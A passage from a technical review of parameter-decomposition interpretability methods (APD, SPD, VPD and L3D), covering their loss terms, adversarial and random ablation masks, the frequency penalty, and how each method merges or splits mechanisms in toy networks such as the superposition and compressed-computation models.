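Each $r$ averages 0.5, so the surplus copies and the residual cancel on average and the mean output is still 1. But each $r$ also has a variance of 1/12. The surplus copies contribute $(N-1)/12$ to the variance of the output and the residual contributes $(N-1)^2/12$, for a total of

$$\text{Var}(y) = \frac{N(N-1)}{12}.$$

This variance is 0.17 for two copies and 1.67 for five. SPD compares each masked output with the original separately, so with a squared-error loss the whole variance counts as error. With five copies, this is more than the error of 1 that deleting the mechanism would give. A loss that averaged the outputs over many masks before comparing them with the original would not penalize this variance.

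Deliberately chosen masks could do much more damage. With five copies, keeping them all and removing the residual gives an output of 5, while removing the four surplus copies and keeping the residual gives −3.

APD has some protection against this arrangement even though it doesn't use random masks. Scaling the residual changes the output four times as much as scaling a single copy. If APD ranks components by the size of this effect, ignoring its sign, it will select the residual first, and the output will be wrong unless all the copies are active too. This protection depends on the accuracy of the gradient estimates, which can be badly wrong, for example when an attention pattern is firmly fixed.

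The VPD paper has a further reason for requiring that every combination of unused parts be removable. Suppose a set of components $S_1$ explains the output on input $x_1$, and another set $S_2$ explains the output on $x_2$. A researcher who wants to combine the two explanations needs the union of the sets to work on both inputs:

$$f\Big(x_1 \,\Big|\, \sum_{i \in S_1} \theta_i\Big) \approx f\Big(x_1 \,\Big|\, \sum_{i \in S_1 \cup S_2} \theta_i\Big),$$

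and likewise for $x_2$. Surplus copies break this rule. If the first explanation uses one copy of a mechanism and the second uses another, their union applies the mechanism twice. Each explanation is correct on its own input, but together they describe a network that doesn't exist.

### What VPD adds

VPD's loss is a weighted sum of five terms. Two are reconstruction losses, one with adversarial masks and one with random masks as in SPD. The third is an importance loss, which also comes from SPD. The other two are a frequency penalty and a penalty on the size of whatever the subcomponents leave out of the original weights.

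In the main language-model run, the two reconstruction losses each had a weight of 0.5, the importance loss 0.0002, the frequency loss 0.0001 and the last term 10 million. These weights don't measure how much each term matters, because the raw sizes of the terms differ enormously.

The last term concerns the residual component of each weight matrix,

$$\Delta = W - \sum_c U_c V_c^T .$$

In SPD, anything missing from the sum of the subcomponents was absent from the masked network. VPD adds this residual to the masked network and fixes its importance at 0, so the output has to stay the same however much of the residual remains. This keeps the method from simply putting the negative copies from the example above in the residual. The residual can also have a rank above one, so it could contain more complicated computations than any subcomponent. VPD therefore also penalizes its mean squared size,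 which discourages the method from leaving a mix of unrelated mechanisms there.

A later method deliberately merges mechanisms into one component. Vigouroux and Sharkey, in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, look only for the components that process chosen inputs, from single prompts to large subtasks. A high-rank "catch-all" component handles all other data. Merging mechanisms in the catch-all is acceptable because the researcher isn't trying to explain its contents.

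The adversarial loss uses the same masks as SPD, but an optimizer chooses the values of $r$ to make the reconstruction as bad as possible:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adversarial-recon}} = \max_{r}\; D\big(f(x|W'(x,r)),\, f(x|W)\big).$$

Random masks easily detect five large copies, but they often miss a fault spread thinly across many subcomponents. Suppose 1,000 supposedly unused subcomponents each change the output by 0.01, half of them upward and half downward. With everything switched on, they cancel. Random masks typically move the output by only about 0.09, while an adversary that keeps the 500 upward contributions and removes the others moves it by 5. Random error grows with the square root of the number of subcomponents, while worst-case error grows in proportion to the number itself, so the gap widens as a decomposition gets larger. In the VPD work, training without an adversary produced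 decompositions whose reconstruction an adversary could make worse than random.

### Mechanisms that fit together in one rank-one piece

Ablation tests cannot prevent merging, so only the minimality and simplicity terms can keep mechanisms separate. If a component contains both mechanisms A and B, and has importance 1 whenever the network needs either, no test will remove it when doing so would harm the output. Even a single component that contains the whole network and always has importance 1 passes every ablation test.

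SPD relies on its rank limit to prevent merging. One rank-one subcomponent can't hold two mechanisms that read different directions and write different directions, because their sum has rank two. But if the mechanisms share the direction they read or the direction they write, their sum can still have rank one, so one subcomponent can hold both.

The VPD paper illustrates this with a theoretical network from Gibson's *Ping pong computation in superposition* (2025), in which the neurons form blocks and exactly one small circuit runs on each input. The input specifies two blocks, and the data passes back and forth between them from one layer to the next. A large negative bias keeps the neurons in all the other blocks at zero.

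In the version that the VPD paper describes, layers of width 21 hold 64 rank-one circuits. The circuits fall into groups of eight that share the same origin neurons or the same target neurons. Take a group that shares its origin. Every circuit in the group reads the same direction $v$, but each writes its own direction $u_j$, so their sum is

$$\sum_{j=1}^{8} u_j v^T = \Big(\sum_{j=1}^{8} u_j\Big) v^T ,$$

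which still has rank one. Running this merged piece writes to all eight targets instead of one, but the bias silences the seven wrong ones, so the output doesn't change.

A decomposition can have 64 subcomponents, one per circuit, or eight, one per group. Each input needs exactly one subcomponent either way, so the importance loss is the same. Both decompositions also sum to the original weights and preserve the output under every ablation SPD tests, so SPD's objective does not favor the correct decomposition into 64.

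In general, the importance loss never rewards separating two mechanisms whose sum has rank one. A merged piece has to be important whenever A or B is, so if $g_1$ is its importance,

$$\sum |g_1|^p \le \sum \big(|g_A|^p + |g_B|^p\big),$$

where the sums run over all tokens, the words or word fragments that a language model processes. The two sides are equal if A and B never occur on the same token. If they sometimes do, the merged piece is cheaper, because it is charged once where the separate pieces are charged twice.

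### The frequency penalty

VPD counters this with a penalty that grows slightly faster than in proportion to how often a subcomponent is important. For a batch of $B$ sequences of $T$ tokens each, it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{frequency-minimality}} = \frac{1}{BT} \sum_{c} s_c \log_2(1 + s_c), \qquad s_c = \sum_{b,t} |g_{b,t,c}|^p .$$

If importances are either 0 or 1, $s_c$ is the number of tokens on which subcomponent $c$ is important. A subcomponent that is important on half of the tokens then receives a larger penalty than two subcomponents together that are each important on a quarter of them.

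In the ping pong network, suppose the inputs use all 64 circuits equally often and a batch contains 32,768 tokens. Each of the 64 separate pieces is important on 512 tokens, which gives a total frequency cost of 9.0. Each of the eight merged pieces is important on 4,096 tokens, for a total of 12.0. The importance cost is 1 in both cases, so any positive weight on the frequency penalty favors the correct decomposition into 64 pieces.

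Mechanisms that sometimes occur together are a harder case. Suppose a batch has 1,000 tokens, the network needs A on 250 of them and B on 250, and the sum of A and B has rank one. The costs depend on how many tokens they share:

| Tokens that need both | Importance, separate | Importance, merged | Frequency, separate | Frequency, merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 3.99 | 4.48 |
| 20 | 0.500 | 0.480 | 3.99 | 4.28 |
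| 50 | 0.500 | 0.450 | 3.99 | 3.97 |

With 20 shared tokens, merging A and B lowers the importance loss by 0.020 but raises the frequency penalty by 0.29. Separation therefore gives the lower combined loss only if the frequency weight is more than about 0.07 times the importance weight. VPD set it at 0.5 times, well above this threshold. With 50 shared tokens, merging lowers both terms, so no choice of weights will separate A from B. At VPD's ratio, merging gives the lower combined loss once they share more than 40 tokens, or 16% of each mechanism's total.

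How strongly the objective rewards merging two mechanisms therefore depends on how often they are active together in the data, even if they do entirely different things. For example, merging two unrelated mechanisms that both tend to be active in computer code could incur a smaller penalty than merging two related mechanisms that are never active together.

Bushnaq and colleagues chose the logarithm largely by trial and error, but they also offer a justification based on description length. The idea is that a subcomponent needs more precise numbers if the network uses it more often:

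1. Storing a subcomponent with $b$ bits of precision leaves an error in its weights of about $a_1 2^{-b}$, for some constant $a_1$.
2. On each token where the subcomponent is important, an error of size $\delta$ increases the difference from the original output by about $a_2 \delta^n$, for some constant $a_2$ and whole number $n$. On other tokens it has no effect.
3. If the subcomponent is important on $s$ tokens, the total damage is about $s\,a_2 \delta^n$. Keeping this below a fixed limit requires $b$ to grow as $\tfrac{1}{n}\log_2 s$.

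If a subcomponent is used $s$ times, the description length of each use grows with $\log_2 s$, and adding this up over all uses gives a term in $s \log_2 s$. If the damage grows with the square of the error, a subcomponent needs one more bit of precision each time its number of uses quadruples. This argument assumes that the same error does about the same damage in every subcomponent and on every token, which is unlikely in a real network. It makes the shape of the penalty plausible, but doesn't show that subcomponents with a low penalty are single mechanisms.

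### The same penalty rewards splitting

The frequency penalty depends only on how often a piece is important, so it applies equally to merges and to genuine mechanisms. In the example above, a merged piece covering A and B, which share no tokens, is important on 500 tokens and has a penalty of 4.48. A single real mechanism used on 500 tokens has the same penalty. Splitting that mechanism into two pieces, each for 250 tokens in a different context, lowers the total penalty to 3.99. With ten pieces the total is 2.84, and with 500 pieces, one for each token, it is only 0.50. The importance term stays at 0.500 throughout. Unless something opposes it, the frequency penalty therefore favors splitting the mechanism all the way into a lookup table.

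The ablation tests work against splitting. If all the pieces read the same direction, each has to produce the mechanism's full output on its own tokens. Two such pieces, with a residual of minus one copy, are the two-copy case described earlier. Under random masks the output has a variance of 0.17, and an adversary can move it anywhere from 0 to 2.

VPD's loss weights allow a rough comparison between the reward for splitting and the penalty for it. Halving how often a frequently used piece is important reduces the logarithm in its frequency term by about 1. With a frequency weight of 0.0001, this lowers the loss by 0.0001 on each token that uses the mechanism. The reconstruction losses each have a weight of 0.5, so splitting lowers the total loss only if it increases their sum by less than 0.0002 on those tokens. Duplicating a mechanism with any substantial effect on the model's predictions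 should increase the sum by far more than that, but a mechanism with a very faint effect could still split.

The ablation tests offer no resistance if the pieces read different directions. Suppose a mechanism reads $v_1 + v_2$ and writes $u$, and that activations contain only $v_1$ in one context and only $v_2$ in another. Then

$$u(v_1 + v_2)^T = u v_1^T + u v_2^T ,$$

and each piece on the right is idle in the other's context. The pieces add up correctly and survive every ablation, and they have a lower frequency cost than the original. VPD's objective therefore favors splitting them. But this has the same structure as a ping pong group whose circuits share a target, where splitting is the right answer.

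As in the "cat or car" question, $u(v_1 + v_2)^T$ could count as one mechanism or two. VPD's objective favors two when the contexts rarely occur together. This is a reasonable convention, but the loss provides no evidence about whether the network treats cats and cars as the same thing.

### Batch size and the exponent

The frequency penalty depends on the batch size because it contains a count of tokens, not a proportion. Doubling the batch adds about 1 to the penalty's logarithm for any frequently used subcomponent. This has almost the same effect as adding the frequency weight to the importance weight at the original batch size. The VPD paper uses this relation to simplify the formula.

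For a subcomponent that is important on a quarter of tokens, the penalty per use is 4.99 times the importance weight in a batch of 1,000 tokens and 7.50 times the importance weight in a batch of 32,768, the size VPD used. Changing the batch size without adjusting the importance weight therefore also changes how strongly the method pushes for fewer active parts.

The frequency penalty probably dominated the pressure for sparsity in the main VPD run. The minimality loss at the end of training was 1,102, which must combine the importance and frequency terms. An average token used 205 subcomponents, each adding at most about 1 to the importance term, so the frequency term made up around four fifths of the total, even though it had only half the weight. Consistent with this, the paper recommends lowering the importance weight when raising the frequency weight, and warns that too little frequency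 weight tends to produce fewer subcomponents with several unrelated roles each.

Larger batches also make it harder to separate overlapping mechanisms. At VPD's ratio of weights, mechanisms A and B can share 16% of their tokens in a batch of 1,000 before merging them gives a lower loss. In a batch of 32,768, the limit falls to about 11.5%. Separation still reduces the loss by roughly the same amount per use, but each shared token adds more to the loss because it is counted once for each separate piece.

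For very rare mechanisms, the problem is the reverse, because even a large batch is too small. Suppose the network uses A and B once each per million tokens, on different tokens. A batch of 32,768 tokens will contain both about once in a thousand batches. In all the remaining batches, the penalty is the same whether A and B are merged or separate, so it creates almost no incentive to separate them. A language model may well have many mechanisms this narrow, such as those for individual facts.

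The exponent $p$ sets the penalty for partial importance. With $p = 2$, a subcomponent with an importance of 0.1 adds only 0.01 to the penalty, so 40 of them add 0.4, compared with 1 for a single fully important subcomponent. With $p = 0.4$, each adds about 0.40 and all 40 add 15.9. A mechanism can therefore be spread thinly over many fragments with little penalty when the exponent is high, whereas a low exponent strongly favors concentrating it.

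A high exponent also rewards understating the importance of parts that the network needs. Lowering an importance from 1 to 0.9 reduces the penalty by 0.19 with $p = 2$, but only by 0.04 with $p = 0.4$. But training is much easier with a high exponent, so VPD starts $p$ at 2.0 and lowers it steadily to 0.4 over the run. The average number of subcomponents in use starts high and falls as $p$ falls, so a decomposition that looks badly fragmented halfway through training may not stay that way.

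### When the adversary is too strong

Even if ablation tests are the main defense against splitting, the adversary can be too powerful. If it could choose a new mask for every input, it would reject decompositions that are essentially correct.

Linsefors and Bushnaq's *Circuits in Superposition 2* (2025) explains the source of the trouble by analyzing a network of width $D$ that contains $T$ small circuits, each of width $d$, with at most $z$ active at a time. There are too many circuits for each to have its own neurons, so signals from the active circuits leak into inactive ones, then return to the active circuits as noise in the next layer. For a circuit's average error to stay smaller than its signal, $\sqrt{zTd^2/D^2}$ has to be small. For the error to stay small for every circuit on every input, $\sqrt{z \log T}$ times that quantity has to be small.

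Such a network works because noise from different circuits is uncorrelated and mostly cancels. The VPD paper points out that an adversary can undo the cancellation by removing the inactive circuits whose noise is negative and keeping those whose noise is positive. The 1,000 small contributions in the earlier example could equally be noise of this kind. An adversary could still move the output by 5, even though the decomposition would have no flaw that a researcher would want to fix.

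An adversary this strong could even encourage merging. Suppose a method combined the 1,000 inactive circuits into ten components of 100 each. The adversary would have to keep or remove each group as a whole, and most of the noise within a group would cancel, so the largest shift it could cause would fall from 5 to about 0.4. Merging unrelated circuits would therefore lower the adversarial loss, if the rank limit allowed it.

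Harmless noise and a real fault can look identical on a single input, but applying the same mask to other inputs distinguishes them. The signs of noise contributions change from one input to the next, so a mask tuned to the first input typically moves the output on another by only about 0.22. With a systematic fault, such as surplus copies of a mechanism, the signs stay the same, and the mask moves the output by 5 whenever the fault is present.

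Bushnaq and colleagues therefore make the adversary reuse its masks. When they evaluate a decomposition, the adversary must choose one value of $r$ for each subcomponent and apply it to the whole batch. Sharing masks over the entire dataset would be better still, but it would take too much computation.

Training uses a version that takes less compute. Each position in the batch has its own values of $r$, which carry over from one training step to the next while the text at that position changes. The adversary makes three small updates per step, which usually move each value by around 0.03 on its scale from 0 to 1, too little to tune the masks closely to any particular text. However, the adversary might get stuck with ineffective masks, and the adversarial loss would then be low even though better masks could raise it. Evaluation avoids this by starting from fresh values and making more updates.

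Sharing masks also matches how researchers are likely to use a decomposition. The VPD paper gives the example of removing a model's knowledge of biology by switching off the subcomponents that matter only in biology contexts. This applies one mask to every input, and the mask is very unlikely to match the noise on any one of them. If it did, only that input would be affected, whereas a systematic fault could change the model's behavior on many inputs unrelated to biology.

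How strong the adversary should be is still an open question. The VPD decomposition withstands a short attack but not a long one, and Bushnaq and colleagues don't consider complete robustness desirable. They suggest requiring robustness to the ablations that researchers might realistically perform, on the inputs they care about. They also acknowledge that the inactive circuits in a crowded network slightly affect the output. Leaving these circuits out makes a description much shorter but slightly less accurate, and the strength of the adversary helps determine how much inaccuracy the method allows.

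## Toy networks: methods that fix the number of active parts

Braun and colleagues tested APD, and Chrisman and colleagues tested L3D, on toy networks for which they had an expected answer. In both methods the researcher sets $k$, which limits how many parts can be active. In APD, $k$ is the average number of active components per input, while in L3D it is a fraction of all the available parts. Both limits apply to a whole batch, not to each input.

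### Five inputs in two dimensions

Anthropic researchers introduced the toy model of superposition in 2022. It compresses a list of numbers into a smaller space and then tries to restore it. The smallest version has five inputs and two hidden units. Each input is zero 95% of the time and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network computes

$$\hat{x} = \text{ReLU}(W^T W x + b),$$

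where $W$ has two rows and five columns. Column $c$ is the direction in the hidden space that represents input $c$. In a trained network, the five columns often point to the corners of a regular pentagon, 72 degrees apart. Each active input then leaks 31% of its signal into the outputs of its two neighbors, but a negative bias and the ReLU can remove most of the leak. The network can get away with this because two or more inputs are active only about 2% of the time.

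The method should find five components, each containing one column of $W$ and zeros everywhere else. They add up to $W$, each has rank one, and the network needs column $c$ only when input $c$ is active. Standard matrix factorizations such as singular value decomposition can't find these components, because they produce at most two components for a matrix with two rows.

APD found the mechanisms' directions almost exactly. Braun and colleagues compared each column of $W$ with the same column in the best-matching component, and the average cosine similarity was 0.998. In a larger version with 40 inputs, 10 hidden units and 50 available components, it was 0.996. The components were too small, however, with average lengths of 0.893 and 0.935 times the true ones. This shrinkage lowers the simplicity loss and leaves a little of each mechanism in other components. Braun and colleagues suspect that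 the components picked up small amounts of each other's mechanisms because this helps reproduce the noise from overlapping inputs.

Neither of these scores can detect merging. A single component equal to all of $W$ would score a perfect 1 on both, because every column would have the right direction and length. The plotted components rule out merging in the five-input network, since each contains essentially one column.

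The smaller network was harder to decompose. APD worked on it only after the researchers computed the attributions from the sum of the components instead of the original network, a change that didn't help elsewhere. Sharkey told Filan that vectors in two dimensions have little room to move past each other without interfering. He described the 40-input version as easier but still "pretty hard".

### One hundred functions on fifty neurons

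The compressed-computation model has to compute more functions than it has neurons. It receives 100 inputs, each active 1% of the time with a value between −1 and 1, and should output $x_i + \text{ReLU}(x_i)$ for each. A fixed random matrix embeds the inputs in a space of 1,000 dimensions. A single layer of 50 neurons reads from this space and adds its result back to it.

The simplest strategy would give each of the first 50 inputs its own neuron and ignore the rest. The trained network does better by spreading each function over several neurons and using each neuron for several functions. Whether this is true computation in superposition is disputed. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (2026) argues that it probably is not, while *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) argues that it likely is when the network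 is trained with a different loss.

Braun and colleagues considered 100 components the right answer, one for each input's function. They ran APD with 130 because some components "die" during training, meaning no input activates them any more. With $k$ set to 1.28, APD found a component for every function, and each component used largely the same neurons as the original network did for that function.

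Braun and colleagues then removed half of the components at random. The error rose only slightly when they spared the components for the active inputs, but it rose a lot when those components were among the ones removed. The components had therefore mostly specialized. But the errors in both tests formed two clusters, which they traced to components that also contained part of a second function. Removing such a component did little harm unless the input for its second function was active.

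### Too many active components, or too few

Inputs to this network have one active value on average, so a batch of 256 inputs averages 256 active values, though 16 more or fewer is normal. With $k = 1$, which matches the average, about half of the batches have more active values than APD can assign components to. With $k = 1.28$, APD can use about 328 components per batch, which is almost always enough, but an average batch then has about 72 more active components than it needs.

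APD has to activate these surplus components on some inputs, and training then encourages splitting computation among components. At $k = 1.28$, a noticeable minority of functions were split across several components. When Braun and colleagues allowed only one component per input, the error for these functions was large.

Training with $k = 1$ reduced this splitting but caused more components to merge two complete functions. If a batch has more active values than components, a component that handles two functions improves the match to the original output. Such a component also has a higher simplicity loss, but evidently not high enough to prevent merging.

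The simplicity loss also barely penalized splitting. With the exponent $p$ at 0.9, as in this experiment, cutting a rank-one piece into two equal halves raises the loss by only 7%. With $p = 1$, which Braun and colleagues used for two other networks, it doesn't raise the loss.

They also tested a version with the 50 neurons divided equally between two layers, again using $k = 1.28$ but with 200 available components. APD found components that spanned both layers, an advantage over the many methods that can only analyze one layer at a time. But more components contained two functions than in the one-layer network, and some functions were again split.

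Limiting each component to rank one in every layer largely fixed both problems. Two of these functions have a combined rank of two, so they no longer fit in one component. The splitting almost disappeared, even at $k = 1.28$. Apollo Research also reported that restricting the rank made APD more stable, and suspected that top-$k$ selection caused the remaining mixing. This remedy relies on knowing that the mechanisms are simple, because a rank-one limit would force APD to split any mechanism of higher rank.

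### A disputed answer for the output matrix

The compressed-computation network may contain such a mechanism. The layer has an input matrix, which carries signals to the neurons, and an output matrix, which carries the results back. APD divided both into roughly 100 pieces, as its designers expected. In the SPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues agreed with this division of the input matrix, but concluded that the output matrix is a single mechanism of rank 50, which the network uses whenever any input is active. They attributed APD's division of the output matrix to a poor choice of $k$.

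Arithmetic supports the SPD paper. Its decomposition needs one component for each active value, which averages 1 per input, plus the output component on the 63% of inputs with at least one active value. That makes about 1.63 components per input, so a limit of 1.28 would have ruled out this decomposition even if APD had found it. Three of the APD paper's five authors also wrote the SPD paper, so they were revising their own earlier answer. Researchers can misidentify the correct decomposition even in a toy network, where it is easier to work out.

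At least the input matrix remains a standard test. In July 2026, Vigouroux and Sharkey still counted 100 mechanisms in it, and their targeted method recovered three chosen mechanisms when given as few as five subcomponents.

### How carefully APD had to be tuned

Braun and colleagues also built a network by hand to compute four wave-shaped functions of one number. Each function has ten neurons of its own, spread over two layers, and a control bit that turns it on 5% of the time. The network was particularly difficult to divide with APD, even though the functions share no neurons, and small changes to the settings caused large divergences. The researchers showed a hand-picked result in which each of the four components mostly matched one function. But one component lacked its output weights in the first layer and another lacked them in the second. These weights seemed to have ended up in other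 components.

The settings for the five networks show no simple rule that would predict a good $k$:

| Network | Average active inputs or functions | $k$ | Weights of the faithfulness, minimality and simplicity losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superposition, 5 inputs | 0.25 | 0.211 | 1, 1, 0.7 |
| Superposition, 40 inputs | 2 | 1 | 1, 10, 20 |
| Compressed computation, one layer | 1 | 1.28 | 1, 1, 10 |
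| Compressed computation, two layers | 1 | 1.28 | 1, 2, 7 |
| Hand-coded functions | 0.2 | 0.222 | 0.1, 5, 5 |

In the 40-input network, $k$ was only half the average number of active inputs. Because the active values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, APD would lose only an eighth of the total squared signal by ignoring the smaller half of them. Still, knowing the number of active inputs would not have been enough to determine the right $k$. The weight of the simplicity loss relative to the minimality loss also varied, from 0.7 to 10.

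Braun and colleagues say that many of these differences in settings between experiments did not come from careful comparisons, and that they would expect similar results with more uniform settings. They found that the learning rate, number of training steps, batch size and $p$ usually had little influence, but that the loss weights and, to a lesser extent, $k$ had a significant influence.

The SPD paper is more critical, saying that APD recovered the known mechanisms only for "a very narrow range of hyperparameters" and was especially sensitive to $k$. Neither paper quantifies this range. The SPD paper also reports that APD failed on a superposition network with an identity matrix added in the middle and struggled with networks of more than two layers. Goodfire, the company where the SPD authors now work, gives APD's sensitivity to settings and heavy use of compute as the two reasons for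 replacing it.

The number of available components matters as well as the number that can be active. When Filan asked what happens if it is slightly wrong, Sharkey couldn't recall exactly, but said that APD sometimes learned most of the features and missed a few, and sometimes gave much noisier results or failed to train at all. He added that it was hard to isolate the effect of any one setting because so many had to be right.

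### L3D: rebuilding gradients instead of outputs

L3D also selects the top $k$ parts, but it asks them to rebuild a gradient instead of the network's output. For each input $x_i$, L3D measures the divergence $D$ between the network's output and a reference output $y_r$, which is the output on another randomly chosen input. Chrisman and colleagues also considered using a uniform output or the average output as the reference. All three seemed to work in early trials, but they judged a random example to be the least biased. Training then repeats these steps:

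1. Compute the gradient $\nabla_W D$ at the original weights.
2. Multiply the gradient by a learned matrix $V^{\text{in}}$, which gives one strength for each part.
3. Keep the strengths with the largest absolute values across the batch and set the others to zero. With $k = 0.1$, L3D keeps a tenth of them.
4. Multiply the result by a second learned matrix $V^{\text{out}}$, whose columns are the parts, to get back a gradient over all the weights.
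5. Adjust both matrices to reduce the error, which is the length of the difference between the two gradients divided by the length of the original gradient.

In symbols, L3D looks for matrices such that

$$\nabla_W D \approx V^{\text{out}} \Lambda V^{\text{in}} \nabla_W D,$$

where $\Lambda$ switches off all but the top strengths. The researcher fixes the rank of each part in advance. The parts don't have to add up to the original weights, and the sign of each one is arbitrary.

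Merging two mechanisms, A and B, that the network never uses together does less harm in APD than in L3D. In APD, a component containing both gives the right output on A's inputs, because B's weights are idle there. In L3D, the merged part matches A's gradient poorly because it also points partly along B's. If the two gradients are perpendicular and equally long, a part halfway between them leaves an error of 71% on each. L3D would do just as well, or better, if the part represented only A.

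### Overlapping circuits

Chrisman and colleagues first applied L3D to the five-input superposition network, using five rank-one parts. Each part matched one input, and its direction was almost exactly parallel to the true direction. The error was 19%, which they attributed to interference between inputs that are active together.

In this network, each weight belongs to only one mechanism. Chrisman and colleagues therefore built a harder one, with 10 inputs, 5 hidden units and 10 outputs, in which each output is a different weighted sum of all the inputs. The weights leading to one output now carry information about every input, so the mechanisms overlap. L3D with ten rank-one parts again found one part per input, with an error of 6.4%. Chrisman and colleagues also used the parts to estimate the coefficients of the weighted sums, and the estimates correlated strongly with the true values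 ($r^2 = 0.92$). This check is more demanding than matching parts to inputs because it tests the numbers inside each part.

The lower error is harder to interpret. Chrisman and colleagues had expected error to fall in larger networks, since more dimensions leave more room for directions that barely interfere. But they kept $k$ at 0.1 throughout, which allows an average of half an active part per sample with five parts and one with ten. The second network was therefore allowed twice as many active parts per sample, in addition to having more dimensions.

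### Five inputs that always occur together

The next network had 30 inputs in six groups of five. The inputs in a group were always active or inactive together, but each had its own value. Chrisman and colleagues expected six mechanisms of rank five, and gave L3D eight slots for parts. L3D used one slot for each group, and the other two went unused. Without the two spare slots, training often got stuck in poor solutions. Some extra capacity can help a method find the right answer without causing it to split mechanisms.

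It's debatable whether each group is one mechanism or five. The APD paper's idealized measure of description length is lower for one. It counts $\log_2 C$ bits to identify each active component among $C$ components, plus $\alpha$ bits for each unit of its rank. Five rank-one components take $5\log_2 C + 5\alpha$ bits, while one rank-five component takes $\log_2 C + 5\alpha$. With 32 components, the single component takes 20 fewer bits every time the group is active. If the five inputs sometimes occurred separately, the single component would use $\alpha$ bits on each unneeded unit of rank, so five components would give the shorter description if $\alpha$ were large enough.

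Per-input curvature favors five parts. The values within a group vary independently, so the relative importance of each input's weights changes from sample to sample, which is enough to distinguish their directions. A researcher could also activate one input at a time, although this never happens in the training data.

The L3D experiment can't settle the question, because its eight slots can't hold 30 separate parts. Chrisman and colleagues were surprised that parts of rank one represented the network almost as well as parts of rank five. This can be explained by the fact that L3D gives each part only one strength per sample. Even a rank-five part is a fixed pattern that L3D can make stronger or weaker, so it can't follow five values that vary independently. The result therefore doesn't have to mean that the groups are simpler than expected. The parts show that L3D can separate one group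 from another, but they provide little evidence about what happens inside a group.

### Three slots for five functions

The last toy network squares each of its five inputs, using four hidden layers of ten neurons. Chrisman and colleagues first used five parts of rank two. Each part corresponded to one squaring function, but the error was 32%.

Chrisman and colleagues think much of this error came from $k$. With five parts, a batch of 32 samples has 160 strengths, and L3D keeps only the largest 16. At least half of the samples therefore get no part, and any gradient on those samples counts entirely as error. They suggest that $k$ should have been at least 0.2, enough for one part per sample. The network is also strongly nonlinear, so the gradient for one function probably changes direction with the size and sign of its input, which a single fixed part can't reproduce.

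The next experiment varied the number of slots, using rank-one parts. With three slots, L3D learned three of the five functions and left out the other two. It did not merge functions to cover all five, which fits the incentive described above. APD has less freedom to leave functions out, because its components must add up to the original weights and reproduce the output. With too few components, L3D should therefore omit functions, while APD should merge them. Omissions are easier to notice because they cause a high error.

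With 10 and 15 slots the error fell, and every part that L3D used still belonged to a single function. Chrisman and colleagues report only "a few more dead subnetworks" at these sizes. There are five functions, so some probably had several live parts. That could be fragmentation, but it could also be legitimate if squaring needs more than one rank-one part. The budget again grew with the number of slots, from 0.3 parts per sample with three slots to 0.5, 1 and 1.5 with more, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the error fell because L3D had more parts or because it could use more of them at once.

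Moving the weights along one part mostly changed the output for that part's own function. Large moves also affected other outputs, but much less. This is good evidence against merging, but it wouldn't reveal fragmentation, because two fragments of one squaring function would both affect the same output.

### Two networks with no known answer

Chrisman and colleagues also ran quick trials on two real models, with little tuning. They split one attention block of an 8-million-parameter language model, trained on the TinyStories dataset of children's stories, into 100 parts. The error was 40%, but most of the parts seemed to have a recognizable role. For example, one part responded to "Once upon" and affected the prediction of "a".

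Some parts may have been fragments or merges. At least three responded mainly to the end of a sentence and affected how the next one would begin. Another responded to the start of the name "Finny", to opening quotation marks and to "He did", where the next word is likely to be "not". These might be errors, or they might reflect how the model works. Lists of the inputs that affect each part most can't settle this, and Chrisman and colleagues had no known algorithm to compare the parts with.

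In one block of MobileNet, a small image classifier, 40% of the 100 parts died. The error was lower, at 23%, but many parts were harder to interpret than those from the language model.

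## Toy networks: methods that learn which parts are needed

SPD replaces APD's fixed $k$ with small networks, one per subcomponent, that estimate for each input how much of that subcomponent the original network needs. In the SPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues tested the method on four trained toy networks from the APD work and on three new ones, two with an inserted identity matrix and one with three layers. They report no results for the hand-built network of four wave-shaped functions, which had been particularly hard for APD.

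### Predicting importance

The predictor for a subcomponent $U_c V_c^T$ takes one input, the dot product of $V_c$ with the incoming activations, and passes it through one hidden layer to output the causal importance. The hidden layer had 16 neurons in every experiment except the three-layer network, where it had 128. The prediction can therefore depend only on how strongly the subcomponent's own input is present. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that this limitation could lead the predictors to mark some subcomponents as needed when later layers ignore their output. VPD replaced the separate predictors with one shared transformer that receives the activations entering every matrix.

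Learning the importances removes several of APD's difficulties. The number of active parts can vary freely, so no batch has to activate surplus components or merge two functions to match a fixed number. In APD, a wrong selection could go uncorrected because components outside the top $k$ received no gradient, whereas in SPD a subcomponent with importance 0 still gets a random mask and is usually partly switched on, so training has a chance to correct it. The importance loss depends on whether the network needs a subcomponent rather than on its size, so shrinking the weights no longer lowers the loss.

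The researcher still has to choose the weight of the importance loss. According to the SPD paper, any weight above zero would be enough if batches had no noise, arithmetic were exact and unused mechanisms had no effect on the output. In practice, the weights ranged from 0.003 for the smallest networks to 0.000005 for the three-layer one. Part of this 600-fold gap probably comes from differences in the scale of the other losses. Bushnaq and colleagues call the importance weight much more forgiving than $k$, but don't measure the difference. According to Goodfire's *Towards Scalable Parameter Decomposition*, SPD "still exhibits non-trivial sensitivity" to its settings.

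### Superposition without shrinkage

For the superposition network with five inputs and two hidden units, SPD had 20 subcomponents available. It used five, one per column of $W$, and shrank the other 15 to almost nothing. Different random starts gave the same result. SPD also found one subcomponent per column in the 40-input network. The table compares the two methods on the scores described earlier, where 1 is a perfect match in direction or length:

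| Network | Direction, APD | Direction, SPD | Length, APD | Length, SPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 inputs, 2 hidden units | 0.998 | 1.000 | 0.893 | 0.993 |
| 40 inputs, 10 hidden units | 0.996 | 1.000 | 0.935 | 1.010 |
| 5 inputs, with identity matrix | – | 1.000 | – | 0.992 |
| 40 inputs, with identity matrix | – | 1.000 | – | 1.031 |

A perfect direction score is stronger evidence in SPD than it would be in APD, because the columns of a rank-one subcomponent all lie along the same line. If one subcomponent represented two neighboring columns of the pentagon, which are 72 degrees apart, the best compromise would score only 0.81 on each. A score of 1.000 therefore rules out this kind of merge. The length score helps detect splitting, since two equal halves of a column would each score 0.5.

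The remaining errors are small, but they may not all be random. In the 40-input network with an identity matrix, the subcomponents were 3.1% too long on average, with a standard deviation of only 0.1%. Either other subcomponents offset this excess, or the subcomponents sum to slightly more than the original weights.

### An identity matrix in the middle

The two networks with an identity matrix compute

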